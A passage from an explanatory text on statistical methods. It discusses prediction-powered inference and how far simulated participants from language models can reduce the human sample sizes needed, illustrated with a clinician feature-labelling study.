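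Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many participants this saves. With n people, N additional simulated scores and a correlation of ρ between human and simulated scores, the variance of the estimate at the best λ is

variance = (σ²/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(n + N))

The n people are therefore worth as much as n / (1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)) people without a simulator. For 100 people and 5,000 simulated scores, this gives:

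| Correlation | The 100 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.6 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 268 |

More simulated scores would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would raise the 155 to only 156. Chen and colleagues found that the gains level off at about 10 to 20 simulated scores per person.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The participants and the additional people come from the same population. If the participants are volunteers from one teaching hospital, the additional people can't be psychiatrists in general.
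- The simulator was not trained on the data used in the estimate.
- The participants' results are independent of one another.
- There are enough participants for the formula, which is an approximation. Chen and colleagues found it least reliable below about 25.

The simulator's scores have to differ between people in roughly the way the real scores do, but they don't have to be accurate or unbiased. An oracle is of little use because it gives every clinician with the same starting code the same result. A simulator would need to use clinicians' specialty or experience to predict who will do well, which may be difficult.

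The same applies when comparing methods. A simulator may correctly predict that feature labelling beats instance labelling, but it makes the comparison more precise only if it also predicts who does better within each group. With a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual results in every group, the requirement would drop from 36 people to 23, which is already in the range where the formula is least reliable.

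Rare outcomes are another obstacle. In one example, Chen and colleagues wanted to estimate the proportion of skin images that show a melanoma, which was just 1.8%. A classifier with an AUC of 0.83 reduced the number of images that needed a confirmed diagnosis only from 1,334 to 1,296.

A language model may be more useful for estimating how people answer individual questions. Psychiatrists could judge a random sample of the 989 hospital codes while the model judges all of them, and the two sets of judgments could be combined to estimate what share of the codes psychiatrists would accept for "anxiety". The model can probably predict which codes people accept better than it can predict which psychiatrist will do well.

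### When simulated participants support claims about people

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) ask when results from language models can count as evidence about human behaviour. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests a stated hypothesis. Many researchers show that a language model resembles people in one setting and then treat the model and people as interchangeable in another. Hullman and colleagues accept this for much exploratory work but not for confirming a hypothesis.

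Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they describe two conditions under which a language model's answers could simply replace people's.

The first is that the model's training data did not include the material it is tested on. If it did, good results would be weak evidence of how the model handles new material. This would be a problem for any attempt to repeat Lage and Doshi-Velez's experiments with a language model as the user. The paper's appendix, public since 2020, lists the features of each concept, so the model could do well by remembering those lists.

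The second condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researchers want to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a regression biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Such bias can occur when errors are more common in one of the groups being compared. In the missing study, a language model that reads hundreds of charts without tiring could make instance labelling look better than it is for clinicians, which could change the ranking of methods.

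Checking the second condition requires human data from the same study. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference for confirmatory work, because these methods measure the simulator's errors and correct for them.

Hullman and colleagues report that when Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. An uncorrected simulated study could therefore easily find an advantage for feature labelling even if clinicians gain nothing from it.

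So far, the correction has only modestly reduced the number of people needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project, on social surveys, increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. By Chen and colleagues' formula, both results correspond to a correlation of about 0.35, well below the 0.6 that would make 100 people as informative as 155. Hullman and colleagues expect better models and methods to help, but some of the variation in people's answers may be impossible for any model to predict.

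They also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the simulator's errors would be equally satisfied using only that data. In the feature-labelling study, a correlation of 0.35 would reduce the number of clinicians needed in each group from 36 to 31 or 32. Building and checking a simulator might well cost more than recruiting the extra clinicians.
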